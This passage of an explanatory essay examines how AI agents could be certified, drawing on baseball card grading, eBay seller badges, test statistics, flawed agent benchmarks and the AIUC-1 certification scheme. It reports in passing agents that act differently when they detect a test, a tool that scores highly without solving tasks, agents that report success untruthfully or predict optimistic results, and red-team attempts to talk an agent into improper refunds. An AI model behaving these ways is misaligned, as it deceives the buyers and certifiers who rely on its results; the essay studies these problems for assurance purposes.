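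Certifiers can reduce this risk by combining a standard test, which lets buyers compare products, with unannounced checks in ordinary use. Certifiers of AI agents would need both, because a seller could program an agent to be more careful with requests from the certifier's account.

### Baseball cards with and without a grade

Baseball card buyers have a rare choice between certified and uncertified versions of almost the same product. Collectors' cards are worth more in better condition, which experts rate out of 10. For $6 to $20, a grading company would inspect a card, seal it in a tamper-evident plastic case, and give it a serial number that anyone could look up online.

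*Price, Quality and Reputation* (Jin and Kato, 2005) followed 1,124 eBay auctions of five well-known cards for seven months in 2001. About a third were for ungraded cards. Buyers couldn't examine the cards, and blurry photographs rarely showed worn corners, so many sellers claimed that a card was in excellent condition. Buyers paid 33% more for an ungraded card if the seller claimed a grade of 9 rather than a lower one, and 51% more if the seller claimed a 10.

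Buyers had good reason to doubt sellers' claims about the quality of ungraded cards. In May 2001, a Ken Griffey Jr. card with a professional grade of 10 sold for about $1,450, while an ungraded one whose seller claimed it was a 10 sold for about $94. A seller who believed the claim could have had the card professionally graded for $20 or less.

Jin and Kato paid for 107 ungraded cards on eBay, about half of them from the sellers making the boldest claims, and sent the ones that arrived to be graded. Of the 100 purchases in their main analysis, 11 were frauds in which the card was counterfeit or never arrived.

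| | Boldest claims | Modest claims or none |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 9 | 2 |
| Average grade of genuine cards | 7.30 | 7.37 |
| Average grade, counting frauds as zero | 6.06 | 7.05 |

The claims were not useful for judging quality and were a warning sign of fraud. The study is small and covers only five cards, but it measures quality directly instead of inferring it from prices. Jin and Kato think the most likely explanation is that some inexperienced buyers believed the claims.

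Sellers with high ratings from past customers were less likely to commit fraud, but their genuine cards were no better than other sellers'. Customers mostly rated sellers on prompt delivery, and few commented on a card's condition.

Sellers could also build up a good rating and then exploit it. One seller completed seven honest sales and waited more than three weeks, until eBay had deleted the details of what was sold. Then 25 of the next 27 auctions were frauds, all within a week, and the seller abandoned the account. In a marketplace for AI agents, a seller could earn good ratings with a simple scheduling agent and then use them to sell one that handles payments. Separate ratings for each product and a verified identity for each seller would make this harder.

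### When a marketplace badge is worth most

eBay also gives badges to sellers with good records. These are the closest precedent for badges in an online store for AI agents, because the marketplace sees every seller's sales and complaints and can show the badge beside each listing.

Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, compared near-identical listings on eBay's British site from sellers with and without its "top rated seller" badge. The badge increased demand most where few rivals had one, where many sellers were competing, and where the seller had a short record. This would make sense if buyers use the badge to choose among many sellers. If so, a start-up selling an AI agent would gain more from a badge than a famous company would, as long as it could afford to qualify.

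Retailers use the UL mark to keep out unsafe products, so it is still useful when every lamp on the shelf has one. An agent store could likewise require a basic safety certificate for entry, but a badge meant to guide customers' choices would have to be selective.

Making a badge more selective also changes which sellers enter the market. Suppose agents' value to buyers is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and buyers see only whether an agent has a badge. The store raises the minimum value for a badge from $50 to $80.

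| Agent's value | Price with the bar at $50 | Price with the bar at $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Below $50 | $25 | $40 |
| $50 to $80 | $75 | $40 |
| Above $80 | $75 | $90 |

When a marketplace makes its badge harder to earn, the best sellers gain because they no longer share it with middling ones. The worst also gain, because the middling sellers who lose their badges raise the average value of agents without one. The market therefore becomes more attractive to the best and worst sellers and less attractive to those in the middle. As with any pass mark, sellers just below the bar have the most reason to improve.

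Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar*, used data from hundreds of product categories to study what happened when eBay made its badge harder to earn. The paper's 2018 draft, *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, reports that more new sellers entered the categories where the badge had become harder to get, until the market settled. The quality of new sellers spread towards both extremes, and average quality rose slightly. Some existing sellers improved their service to keep the badge.

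Growth in the number of low-quality sellers matters more for a store that sells AI agents than it did for eBay, because a bad agent can leak a customer's data, which may cost far more than a late parcel. A store that makes its badges harder to earn should therefore also set a minimum standard for agents without a badge.

### Judging sellers by results or by effort

eBay has also changed what its badge measures. A redesign in 2016 removed most customer reports from the criteria and added direct measures of what sellers did. Hui, Jin and Liu, in *Designing Quality Certificates*, explain the choice. Customer reports are closer to what buyers care about, but they also reflect bad luck that a seller can't control, which can discourage effort.

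Luck matters most for small sellers. Suppose a store gives a badge to any seller with no more than one complaint in its last 50 sales. A good seller, with a 1% chance of a complaint on each sale, would miss the badge about 9% of the time, while one with a 4% chance would earn it about 40% of the time.

Measures of a seller's effort are less affected by luck than measures of outcomes, but they can miss what matters. A store could check that the seller of an AI agent answers support requests within a day and fixes reported faults within a week. The seller controls both, but neither would show whether the agent gets its work right. Test results fall between effort and outcome measures, because a certifier can reduce the role of luck by running more tasks.

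### What the successful labels have in common

UL marks, Energy Star labels since 2011 and baseball card grades all depend on tests that someone else can repeat. The products they cover also change little after testing. To guard against changes, UL inspects factories, Energy Star's certifiers retest models already on the market, and card graders seal each card in a case.

Sellers also need to face a penalty for cheating. A manufacturer can lose the UL mark or appear on the EPA's public list of disqualified models. On eBay in 2001, a dishonest seller could start again under a new name and lose almost nothing. Even severe penalties deter cheating only if sellers expect to be caught, and Volkswagen evidently did not.

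Powerful buyers help only if they also insist on checks. Federal agencies already had to buy energy-efficient products, such as those with the Energy Star label, when the Government Accountability Office submitted fake products for the label. This demand made a false label more valuable, and real firms contacted two of the fake companies about buying their products. Baseball card grading worked without a powerful buyer because it cost at most $20 and could add more than $1,000 to the price of a perfect card. Testing an AI agent costs far more, so sellers are less likely to do it unless a large customer, an insurer or a store requires it.

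Stability is the hardest of these conditions for AI agents to meet. A store could imitate the card graders' sealed case by running the certified version on its own computers and removing the badge whenever the seller uploaded a new version. But if another company supplied the underlying AI model, that company could still change it.

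## Can an AI agent be tested reliably enough to certify?

A certifier can show that an agent seldom makes common mistakes in a narrow use. Showing that it almost never makes a rare and expensive mistake is much harder. The next update to the agent can make either result out of date. Whether such tests can support a market depends on how many bad agents they pass.

### What the certifier tests

An agent is a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and data, and the seller or its suppliers can change any of these overnight. The parts around the model can greatly affect its performance. On *AlphaEval* (2026), a set of 94 tasks from companies that use agents in their business, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 when running in Claude Code and 53.45 when running in Codex. Scores also varied by field, from 62.0 for technology research to 30.0 for human resources. A certificate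 for "an agent based on Opus 4.6" would therefore be of little use to a human resources department.

Chan and colleagues distinguish an agent from an agent instance, the copy that serves one user and has its own history, memory and tools. Two customers' instances of the same product can behave differently, so a certificate needs to list the changes a customer can make and still be covered.

One proposal is for certificates that work somewhat like the ones that let a browser confirm who owns a website. An issuer would make a claim about an agent, which anyone dealing with the agent could check and the issuer could revoke. Each instance of the agent would carry an ID that links to its certificates, with cryptography to stop other agents from copying the ID.

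An ID doesn't prove that the agent behind it is still the one the certifier tested. To detect changes, the certifier could compute a digital fingerprint of the agent's code, instructions and tool list, which would change if any of those files changed. But the seller can't fingerprint a model that it rents and whose files it can't access. A fingerprint also can't cover everything the agent will read, such as a web page with hidden instructions.

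The certificate also needs to record the evidence behind it. In Mittal's proposal, an agent's listing would give its success rate, the name, date and size of the test, the model version and an expiry date, perhaps 30 days away. An independent tester would sign the full record of the test and post it in a public log, so that anyone could repeat the test and expose an invented result. Mittal concedes that people could not use the log to catch a tester who chose tasks that made the agent look good.

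*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act within a user's online accounts, argues that certifiers should also set a stricter standard for tasks that involve irreversible actions or large sums of money.

### How many tests are enough

If an agent fails a share *p* of tasks, its chance of completing *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below *p*, the certifier needs that chance to be at most 5%, so the agent must complete at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) tasks without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives this number as 299 tasks for a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

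For the earlier agent, whose payments average $2,000, a 1% error rate costs $20 per payment and a 0.1% rate costs $2. A buyer might accept 299 tests for an agent that drafts letters but want at least 2,995 for one that makes payments.

Requiring a perfect record can also reject good agents. An agent that fails one task in 1,000 has a tenth of the failure rate that a 1% standard allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 299 tasks. If the certifier runs 473 tasks and allows one failure, buyers get the same assurance and that agent's chance of being rejected falls to about 8%.

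Small tests often can't show whether an agent meets a standard. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that passes 45 of 50 trials. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 79% to 96%, so the certifier can't confirm that it meets an 85% standard and should report the result as inconclusive. To show that it meets the standard, the agent would need to keep passing 90% of trials over about 200 trials.

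Even a large number of tests can leave few for each risk. ElevenLabs's 5,835 tests, for example, come to only about 417 per risk category if spread evenly. Passing all 417, if they were independent, would show only that the failure rate in that category was below about 0.7%.

Tests are rarely independent, because testers often write a few templates and vary the details. If an agent spots one forged email about a change of bank account, it will probably spot others with similar wording. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 tests per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 299 tests are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. A perfect record then rules out only failure rates above roughly 3.3%.

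Adversaries who adapt weaken the statistical evidence further. If an attacker makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, they count as one trial. A certifier can repeat the whole attack with new people starting from scratch, but how much that helps depends on their skill. Suppose a team breaks into 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break into an agent, the odds that the agent is safe rise ninefold. If the team instead breaks into 90% of unsafe agents and 85% of safe ones, a failure raises the odds only 1.5 times, and failures by five separate teams like this raise them less than one failure by the first team. To find a team's break-in rates, the certifier has to test the team on agents already known to be safe or unsafe.

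The test tasks also need to resemble real ones. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the test requests may still resemble actual attacks. Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, as Volkswagen's cars could, and may behave differently during the test.

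### The same task with a different result

An unchanged agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects that automatic tests grade. They ran 12 combinations of model, scaffolding and randomness setting through the whole set ten times each, 60,000 runs in total. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

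Runs still varied with the randomness setting at zero, because small differences early on, such as those from hardware rounding, sent the agent towards a different solution.

| Model and scaffolding | Solved in one try | Solved in all of five tries | Solved at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 15.5% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 49.1% | 76.2% |

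A programmer who can check the answer and try again may care most about the last column. A company whose agent makes payments unattended needs the middle column, which testers can't fill in by running each task only once.

These results cover only open-weight models and one kind of work, but Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern in leading commercial models. When they ran each task five times, none of the models was very consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with simulated technical faults, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. A certifier should therefore repeat each task and vary the wording. But repeats of one task are closely related, so they add less evidence about other tasks than new tasks would, and the certifier has to pay for both.

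*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether recorded passes should count, using five agent set-ups and 108 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. Depending on the set-up, 18% to 46% of tasks changed band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs.

The researchers then checked whether each of 84 recorded passes was stable, whether the benchmark's own grading code gave the same result when rerun, whether the agent had worked out its answer, and whether it had reported its success truthfully. Only 19 met all four conditions. That count is probably too low, because a pass also failed if the researchers couldn't rerun the grading code. On a second benchmark, 42.2% of 180 passes met all four, and instability was the main reason for rejecting the others.

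### When the test itself is wrong

Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified to make it a reliable test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that when the company re-examined 138 problems that one of its models had often failed, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some automatic tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct work. OpenAI had picked problems that were likely to be faulty, so the rate for the whole set is lower.

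The problems were also public. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks, which suggests that the models had seen those tasks in training. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. It then audited that benchmark, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

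A certifier should worry more about tests that pass bad work than about tests that reject correct work, which is unfair to sellers. OpenAI's reviewers judged that 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass, while its automated review flagged 4.1%.

Other kinds of agent benchmark have similar problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reviews ten benchmarks and finds faulty tasks or tools in seven and unsound grading in seven. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing tool that obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. Many of the flaws could be fixed. On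 four of the better-designed benchmarks, repairs cut the share of tasks that the tool could cheat on from nearly all to under 10%.

Certifiers can avoid some of these problems by writing their own tasks, keeping them secret and replacing them regularly. But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding faults in the tasks. A certifier could publish tasks after retiring them, which would let others audit its work without helping sellers prepare for the next test.

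### High scores and useful work

An agent can pass a sound test and still do work that a customer rejects. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, asked four maintainers of software projects to review 296 code changes written by AI, without telling them who had written the changes. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted, so METR adjusted for their strictness. After that adjustment, they would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

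The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise the work, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The study also covered only three projects, and no models released after late 2025. Still, it shows that a certificate based only on automatic tests could overstate how much finished work a buyer will get.

More recent models also do worse when conditions change. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests engineering work, the three strongest models scored on both visible and hidden cases averaged 64 on the visible ones and 48 on the hidden ones. The gap was at most 3.1 points on five tasks where the visible cases resembled the hidden ones, but 67 to 70 points on some others. The agents predicted an average gap of only 5.5 points, so a seller that asks its own agent to predict its performance may get an optimistic answer.

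Test results also depend on how requests are worded. When *RealSWE* (2026) replaced full problem descriptions with the sparse requests that real users write, all seven models solved fewer problems. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, so a buyer relying on the original ranking could have chosen the wrong agent.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes the same kind of disappointment in 28 cases from education, healthcare and software engineering, though these cases don't show how common the problem is. Certifiers can best protect against it by taking test tasks from the work buyers plan to give the agent, including their short, untidy requests, and by having experienced people judge some of the results.

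### How many bad agents a certificate can let through

A test doesn't have to be perfect to support a market. In the earlier example, half of agents are worth $100 and cost $70 to supply, and the rest are worth $20. The seller pays $10 per sale for testing, even if its agent fails. Good agents always pass, and bad ones pass with probability *e*, the false-pass rate.

If every seller applies, *e* bad agents are certified for each good one. A certified agent is then worth (100 + 20*e*)/(1 + *e*) dollars on average. Good sellers need $80 to cover the cost of the agent and the test, so they stay only if *e* is at most one third. At a false-pass rate of 25%, certified agents sell for $84 and good sellers make $4 a sale. Above one third, good sellers leave, only bad agents are certified, and the price falls to $20.

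Bad sellers apply in this example because they expect to profit. At a price of $84, a 25% chance of earning an extra $64 is worth $16, and the test costs $10. If fewer than one in eight bad agents passed, applying would lose bad sellers money on average, even at a price of $100. They would not apply, and buyers could trust the certificate completely even though the test still made mistakes.

Repeated attempts undo this. If a bad seller can quietly take the test twice, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.75², or 43.75%. Certified agents are then worth less than $76 on average, so the market fails even though the certifier runs every test honestly.

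Charging $10 again for the second attempt wouldn't stop bad sellers, since the attempt is worth $16 to them at a price of $84. A retest fee above $16 would stop them, and good sellers in this example would never have to pay it. But some good agents fail real tests, so a high fee would also penalize their sellers. Sellers could avoid the fee by going to another certifier or submitting the agent under a new name, so certifiers would have to share a register of attempts.

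Suppose bad agents fail 1% of tasks and the certifier requires a perfect record. The certifier then needs at least 110 independent tasks to keep the share of bad agents that pass below one third, and 299 to bring it down to 5%. But if those 299 tasks came from the templates described earlier, they would be equivalent to only about 88 independent tasks, and roughly 41% of bad agents would pass. Because that is above one third, the market would fail even though the certifier had apparently run nearly three times as many tests as it needed.

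### Keeping a result current

The simplest way to deal with updates is to retest at fixed intervals, as AIUC-1 does every quarter, but quarterly tests miss two out of three monthly updates. In the example above, testing every version in full would cost $120 per sale over a year, more than a good agent is worth.

Cheaper checks after small updates could fill part of the gap. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates of how independently an agent may act, with a faster review if the developer has made only minor changes. But a quick check reliably catches only frequent failures. A 30-task check has a 96% chance of catching an update that makes an agent fail 10% of the time, but only a 26% chance if the new failure rate is 1%. Sellers also have an incentive to call most changes minor, so a certifier could require a full test after any change to the model, tools or permissions,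 and a short one after everything else.

A certificate that covers only one version of an agent never applies to a version the certifier hasn't tested. But a seller who finds a security fault must either fix it and lose the certificate or leave it in place until the certifier can test the fix. A short grace period for urgent fixes would help, as long as the certificate showed that the agent had changed since its test.

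Monitoring an agent in use provides evidence of how it performs on customers' real work, which a test before sale can't provide. Suppose the certifier checks 299 randomly chosen tasks each month. If it finds no failures, it can be 95% sure that the agent failed on fewer than 1% of that month's tasks. At ten minutes a task, however, checking takes about 50 hours a month. Customers also have to let an outsider read their invoices or contracts, and Chan and colleagues describe private analysis of such records as an unsolved problem. Mittal suggests sending the agent occasional tasks with known answers, which avoids the privacy problem, but good ones are expensive to design.

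Monitoring is especially important if an attacker can wait until after certification. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, shows that no test that ends at certification can limit what happens later if an attacker keeps access to the agent and does nothing until then. In one experiment, a monitor that could permanently withdraw the agent's permission to act cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks. The agent also completed fewer tasks, because the monitor sometimes withdrew permission before the work was finished. A buyer might accept fewer completed tasks for payments, where one violation can cost thousands of dollars, but not for drafting letters that a person will read anyway.

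## Who certifies AI agents now, and who checks the certifiers?

AIUC-1, which ElevenLabs's voice agents hold, is the most prominent certificate written for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including one of Anthropic's founders. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reported that AIUC planned to sell standards, audits and insurance together. A buyer could then learn how safe an agent was and recover some money if the agent caused harm. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, had worked at Anthropic, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani had been chief operating officer of METR.

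### What AIUC-1 covers

The standard has more than 50 requirements in six areas.

| Area | Example of what a seller has to do |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Stop the agent from leaking personal data or trade secrets |
| Security | Have testers try to manipulate the agent |
| Safety | Block harmful answers and subjects outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | Have an outside party test for false answers at least every three months |
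| Accountability | Name the people who approve changes and deal with failures |
| Society | Stop people from using the agent to cause serious harm, such as cyberattacks |

According to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes start-ups to job seekers, AIUC marks each requirement as mandatory or optional and sets how often it must be checked. Two certified agents may therefore have met different requirements. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so an agent certified in January may have passed a different version from one certified in October. A buyer comparing certified agents needs to know which version and which optional requirements each certificate covers.

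The requirements also differ in how much testing they involve. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, advises buyers to look closely at the evidence for the safety and society areas, where a seller can sometimes meet a requirement with documents alone.

### How an agent earns the certificate

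Suppose a start-up sells a customer-support agent that can open tickets, issue refunds and read earlier conversations. AIUC and the start-up first list the agent's tools, the data it can reach and the decisions it must pass to a person. AIUC then tries to make the agent misbehave, for instance by talking it into a refund that breaks the shop's rules. An auditor checks the start-up's records to see, for example, who approves a change of model and whether the company has a plan for a data leak.

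If the agent fails, the start-up can fix it, for example by requiring a person to approve large refunds. AIUC then repeats the failed tests until the agent passes. Buyers benefit from these fixes, but repeating only the failed tests can give a misleading result. Suppose the agent falls for 1% of manipulation attempts, and AIUC finds ten successful ones among 1,000. If the start-up blocks those ten phrasings, the agent will pass all ten repeats but may still fall for nearly 1% of new attempts. AIUC would have to run new tests to detect this.

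A company must renew its certificate every year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every quarter. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results.

The number of tests varies widely. ElevenLabs reported 5,835, while KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 for aIQ Capture, one of its own agents. KPMG's tests covered false answers, high-risk subjects, harmful content and attempts to hijack the agent, among other things. If the agent passed 900 independent tests spread evenly over those four risks, its failure rate on each could still be as high as about 1.3%. According to CFO Dive, KPMG said the tests found no critical or major weaknesses, but cautioned that certification doesn't remove all risk.

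aIQ Capture is an interview tool that KPMG uses internally, so the certificate doesn't help outside buyers choose between products. It may help KPMG sell advice on AI, because the firm can show clients that it follows the practices it recommends.

Other certified companies include Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable. The accounting software company BlackLine joined them in November 2026, calling itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). KPMG announced that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to earn one. Companies seem to value the certificate partly because their rivals don't have it yet, which fits the finding that eBay's badge was worth most where few sellers had one.

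### One company in most of the roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement with the credit ratings that bond issuers paid for before 2008.

Sellers also have a lot of say in what gets certified. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a company decides which of its products count as agents and which to submit. It can also influence which tools and data the certificate covers.

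The seller also chooses the auditor. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first firm AIUC had approved, and its chief executive, Avani Desai, called AIUC-1 "the reference standard for AI agents". The accounting firm Sensiba, which has provisional approval, lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other auditors. The British standards company BSI also offers audits for the scheme (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). All of these firms stand to earn more from audits if buyers start asking for the certificate, so their praise for it is weak evidence of its quality.

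AIUC runs the tests itself, so a seller can shop for a lenient auditor but not a lenient tester. AIUC could withdraw its approval from a careless auditor, but auditors bring it customers, and it would lose some of those customers if it dropped a popular firm. No outside body decides whether AIUC is strict enough with its auditors or its own testers.

AIUC also helps companies prepare for their audits. According to Schellman, AIUC's own team carries out the gap assessment, a review of what a company still has to fix. A tester who has spent weeks advising a company may find it awkward to fail it. Credit rating agencies had the same problem when they advised issuers on planned deals. International rules forbid certifiers of management systems from consulting on the systems they certify.

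Large customers have some influence over the standard. AIUC develops it with help from a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 1000 companies, up from about 60 in February 2026. Many of these companies buy software, so they have reason to want demanding requirements. But KPMG joined the consortium when it earned its certificate, and some other members may also have agents to certify. Dattani said KPMG's certification opened the door to "a broader assurance relationship", so KPMG could be a customer, an adviser on the standard and a business partner at once.

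Combining these jobs can work. UL also writes standards, tests products and issues its own mark, and the people who see products fail are well placed to improve the standard. But rival laboratories, a federal agency and insurers with fire claims to pay have all put pressure on UL. AIUC tells its critics that its insurance business puts similar pressure on it.

### Would AIUC pay for a bad certificate?

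AIUC's founders argue that the company has no reason to pass bad agents because it would bear the losses on those it certifies. This would be a good argument if AIUC did pay for the damage, since a false pass would then cost it money even if buyers never blamed the certificate.

But other insurers seem to carry most or all of the risk. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, reports that traditional insurers hold the risk on their own balance sheets. Why You Should Join also says that a partner insurer, not AIUC, issues the policies. Kvist expected AIUC to lose money at first while it collected data, which could mean that AIUC pays part of the claims, or only that testing agents and arranging policies costs more than it brings in.

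Suppose AIUC charges $50,000 to certify an agent and earns an $8,000 commission on its insurance policy. Based on the certificate, the insurer believes the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. It expects to pay $20,000 a year in claims and keeps $32,000 of the premium after commission. But the agent should have failed certification, and its actual chance of causing the loss is 5%. The insurer's expected claims are then $100,000 a year, so it loses $68,000 a year on average.

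| Share of claims that AIUC pays | AIUC's average gain from the false pass |
|---|---|
| None | $58,000 |
| 10% | $48,000 |
| 50% | $8,000 |
| 100% | −$42,000 |

In this example AIUC would have to pay at least 58% of claims before a false pass cost it money.

The insurer could still punish AIUC by ending the partnership. If AIUC arranges 50 such policies a year, it would lose $400,000 in annual commissions, as well as the insurance that helps it sell certificates. That threat probably restrains AIUC more than its own share of claims does. But the insurer would need several years of claims, or its own tests, to learn that AIUC had been careless. If all 50 agents were sound and each had a 1% chance of a large loss, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one claim in a year. Replacing one of them with the bad agent would raise that to only 42%.

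Some harm from a bad agent never becomes an insurance claim. A company can earn the certificate without buying a policy, and then no insurer loses anything when the agent fails. Companies that do buy a policy choose which risks it covers. According to the digest, a company such as ElevenLabs names its three to five main concerns. If a buyer's concern isn't on that list, no insurer is monitoring that risk.

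Buyers also learn little about a particular agent from the advertised maximum. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that its policies cover up to $50 million in losses. An individual policy can have a lower limit, and the seller usually has to pay the first part of each loss. If a support agent gives away $5,000 in refunds and the policy starts paying at $25,000, the insurer pays nothing. It also pays nothing for mistakes that waste a customer's time but cause no provable financial loss. Insurance therefore gives a certifier more reason to look for rare, expensive failures than for frequent small ones. That is useful, because individual buyers are worst at detecting rare failures, but it doesn't make the certificate a guide to everyday quality.

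The share of AIUC's revenue that comes from insurance isn't public. AIUC earns a certification fee whether or not the agent later fails, so if nearly all of its income comes from these fees, it has much the same incentives as any other certifier that sellers pay. AIUC could make its certification more credible by publishing how much of each claim it pays and how many certified agents have led to claims.

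### What the insurer's price could tell buyers

Kvist compares insurance for AI agents with car insurance, where a driver pays less for a car with airbags. AIUC's tests produce a score that affects the terms of the policy, but the public sees only a pass, so the insurer learns more from the tests than the buyer does.

A buyer could recover some of the detail by asking what the seller pays for insurance. If two support agents handle similar numbers of refunds but one costs three times as much to insure, the insurer probably thinks it is riskier, provided the companies are similar in size and have the same cover. The comparison also depends on insurers knowing enough to set accurate prices, and so far they have few claims to learn from.

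Kvist also told Goldman that independent bodies, not Toyota, run the car industry's crash tests. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, one of the main crash-testing bodies in the United States, and it normally buys the cars it tests from dealers. Carmakers don't choose the tester or decide which model to submit. AIUC lacks this separation because its customers are the companies whose agents it tests.

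An insurer that covers the businesses using agents, rather than the companies selling them, would be closer to the crash-testing model. Cowbell announced such a policy in November 2026 for American businesses that let AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). If Cowbell charged less to customers who used certified agents, it would lose money whenever the certificate was wrong. It could also compare claims across certificates and stop giving discounts for those that didn't predict fewer losses. An insurer with thousands of small customers could learn this much sooner than any one customer could.

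### Certificates for the company, not the agent

Many sellers of AI agents hold certificates for company practices, which buyers can easily mistake for evidence about the agent. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, assignment of responsibility, and procedures for finding and reducing risks. SOC 2 covers a company's general safeguards for the information it holds.

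Suppose two companies sell invoice agents. Both keep a register of risks, investigate every reported error, and have a manager who reviews the register each quarter. One agent pays the wrong account once in 10,000 invoices and the other once in 100. Both companies could earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the certificate shows that someone is responsible for finding errors but doesn't measure how many there are. Sensiba makes the same distinction and points out that companies with the ISO certificate can reuse some of that work for AIUC-1, though it has an interest in the point because it sells services for both. KPMG has both kinds of certificate and earned its ISO one in November 2025.

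| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | An agent and the controls around it | A company's management of AI | A company's safeguards for information |
| Who writes the standard | AIUC, with its consortium | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | The American accountants' institute, the AICPA |
| Who examines the seller | AIUC tests; an auditor gathers evidence | A certification body | An accounting firm |
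| Who approves the auditor or certifier | AIUC | A national accreditation body | State licensing boards, with peer reviews by other accountants |
| Who chooses the auditor or certifier | The seller | The seller | The seller |

Sellers choose their own certifier in all three schemes, so each scheme is open to the pressure that made pollution audits in Gujarat unreliable. The schemes differ in who can discipline a lenient certifier.

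ISO/IEC 42001 has the most layers of checking. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) watches certification bodies carry out real audits before approving them. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* describes how Schellman became the first firm ANAB approved for this standard. A Schellman executive said she had come to value these observed audits because the company under audit can explain when a requirement is impossible to meet. An observer can also notice when an auditor skips something.

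A newer standard, *ISO/IEC 42006* (iTeh Standards, 2025), governs the certification bodies. It covers the choice of audit team, the time an audit should take, follow-up visits, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. The rules on time matter because a certifier can otherwise win customers by promising a quick audit. Accreditation bodies also use the standard when they assess one another.

ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers are under strong oversight, but their certificate is less informative because they don't test the agent. AIUC-1 certification does include tests of the agent, but no outside body oversees the tester. Even when a company holds both certificates, the accreditor's supervision doesn't cover AIUC's tests.

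### The accountants' joint certificate

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certificate. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) says it combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The *Journal of Accountancy*, which the AICPA publishes, reports that the certificate is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

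Buyers who now ask for two reports could ask for one. Combining the reports could also bring AI agents under a profession with an established disciplinary system. An accounting firm that signs a careless SOC 2 report can fail its peer review or, in serious cases, lose its licence, while AIUC faces neither penalty.

Peer reviewers check accountants' work, however. If AIUC keeps running the technical tests, an accountant could do everything properly and still pass on the results of a weak test. The joint certificate would strengthen oversight of the testing only if accountants had to repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, or if reviewers also examined AIUC's work.

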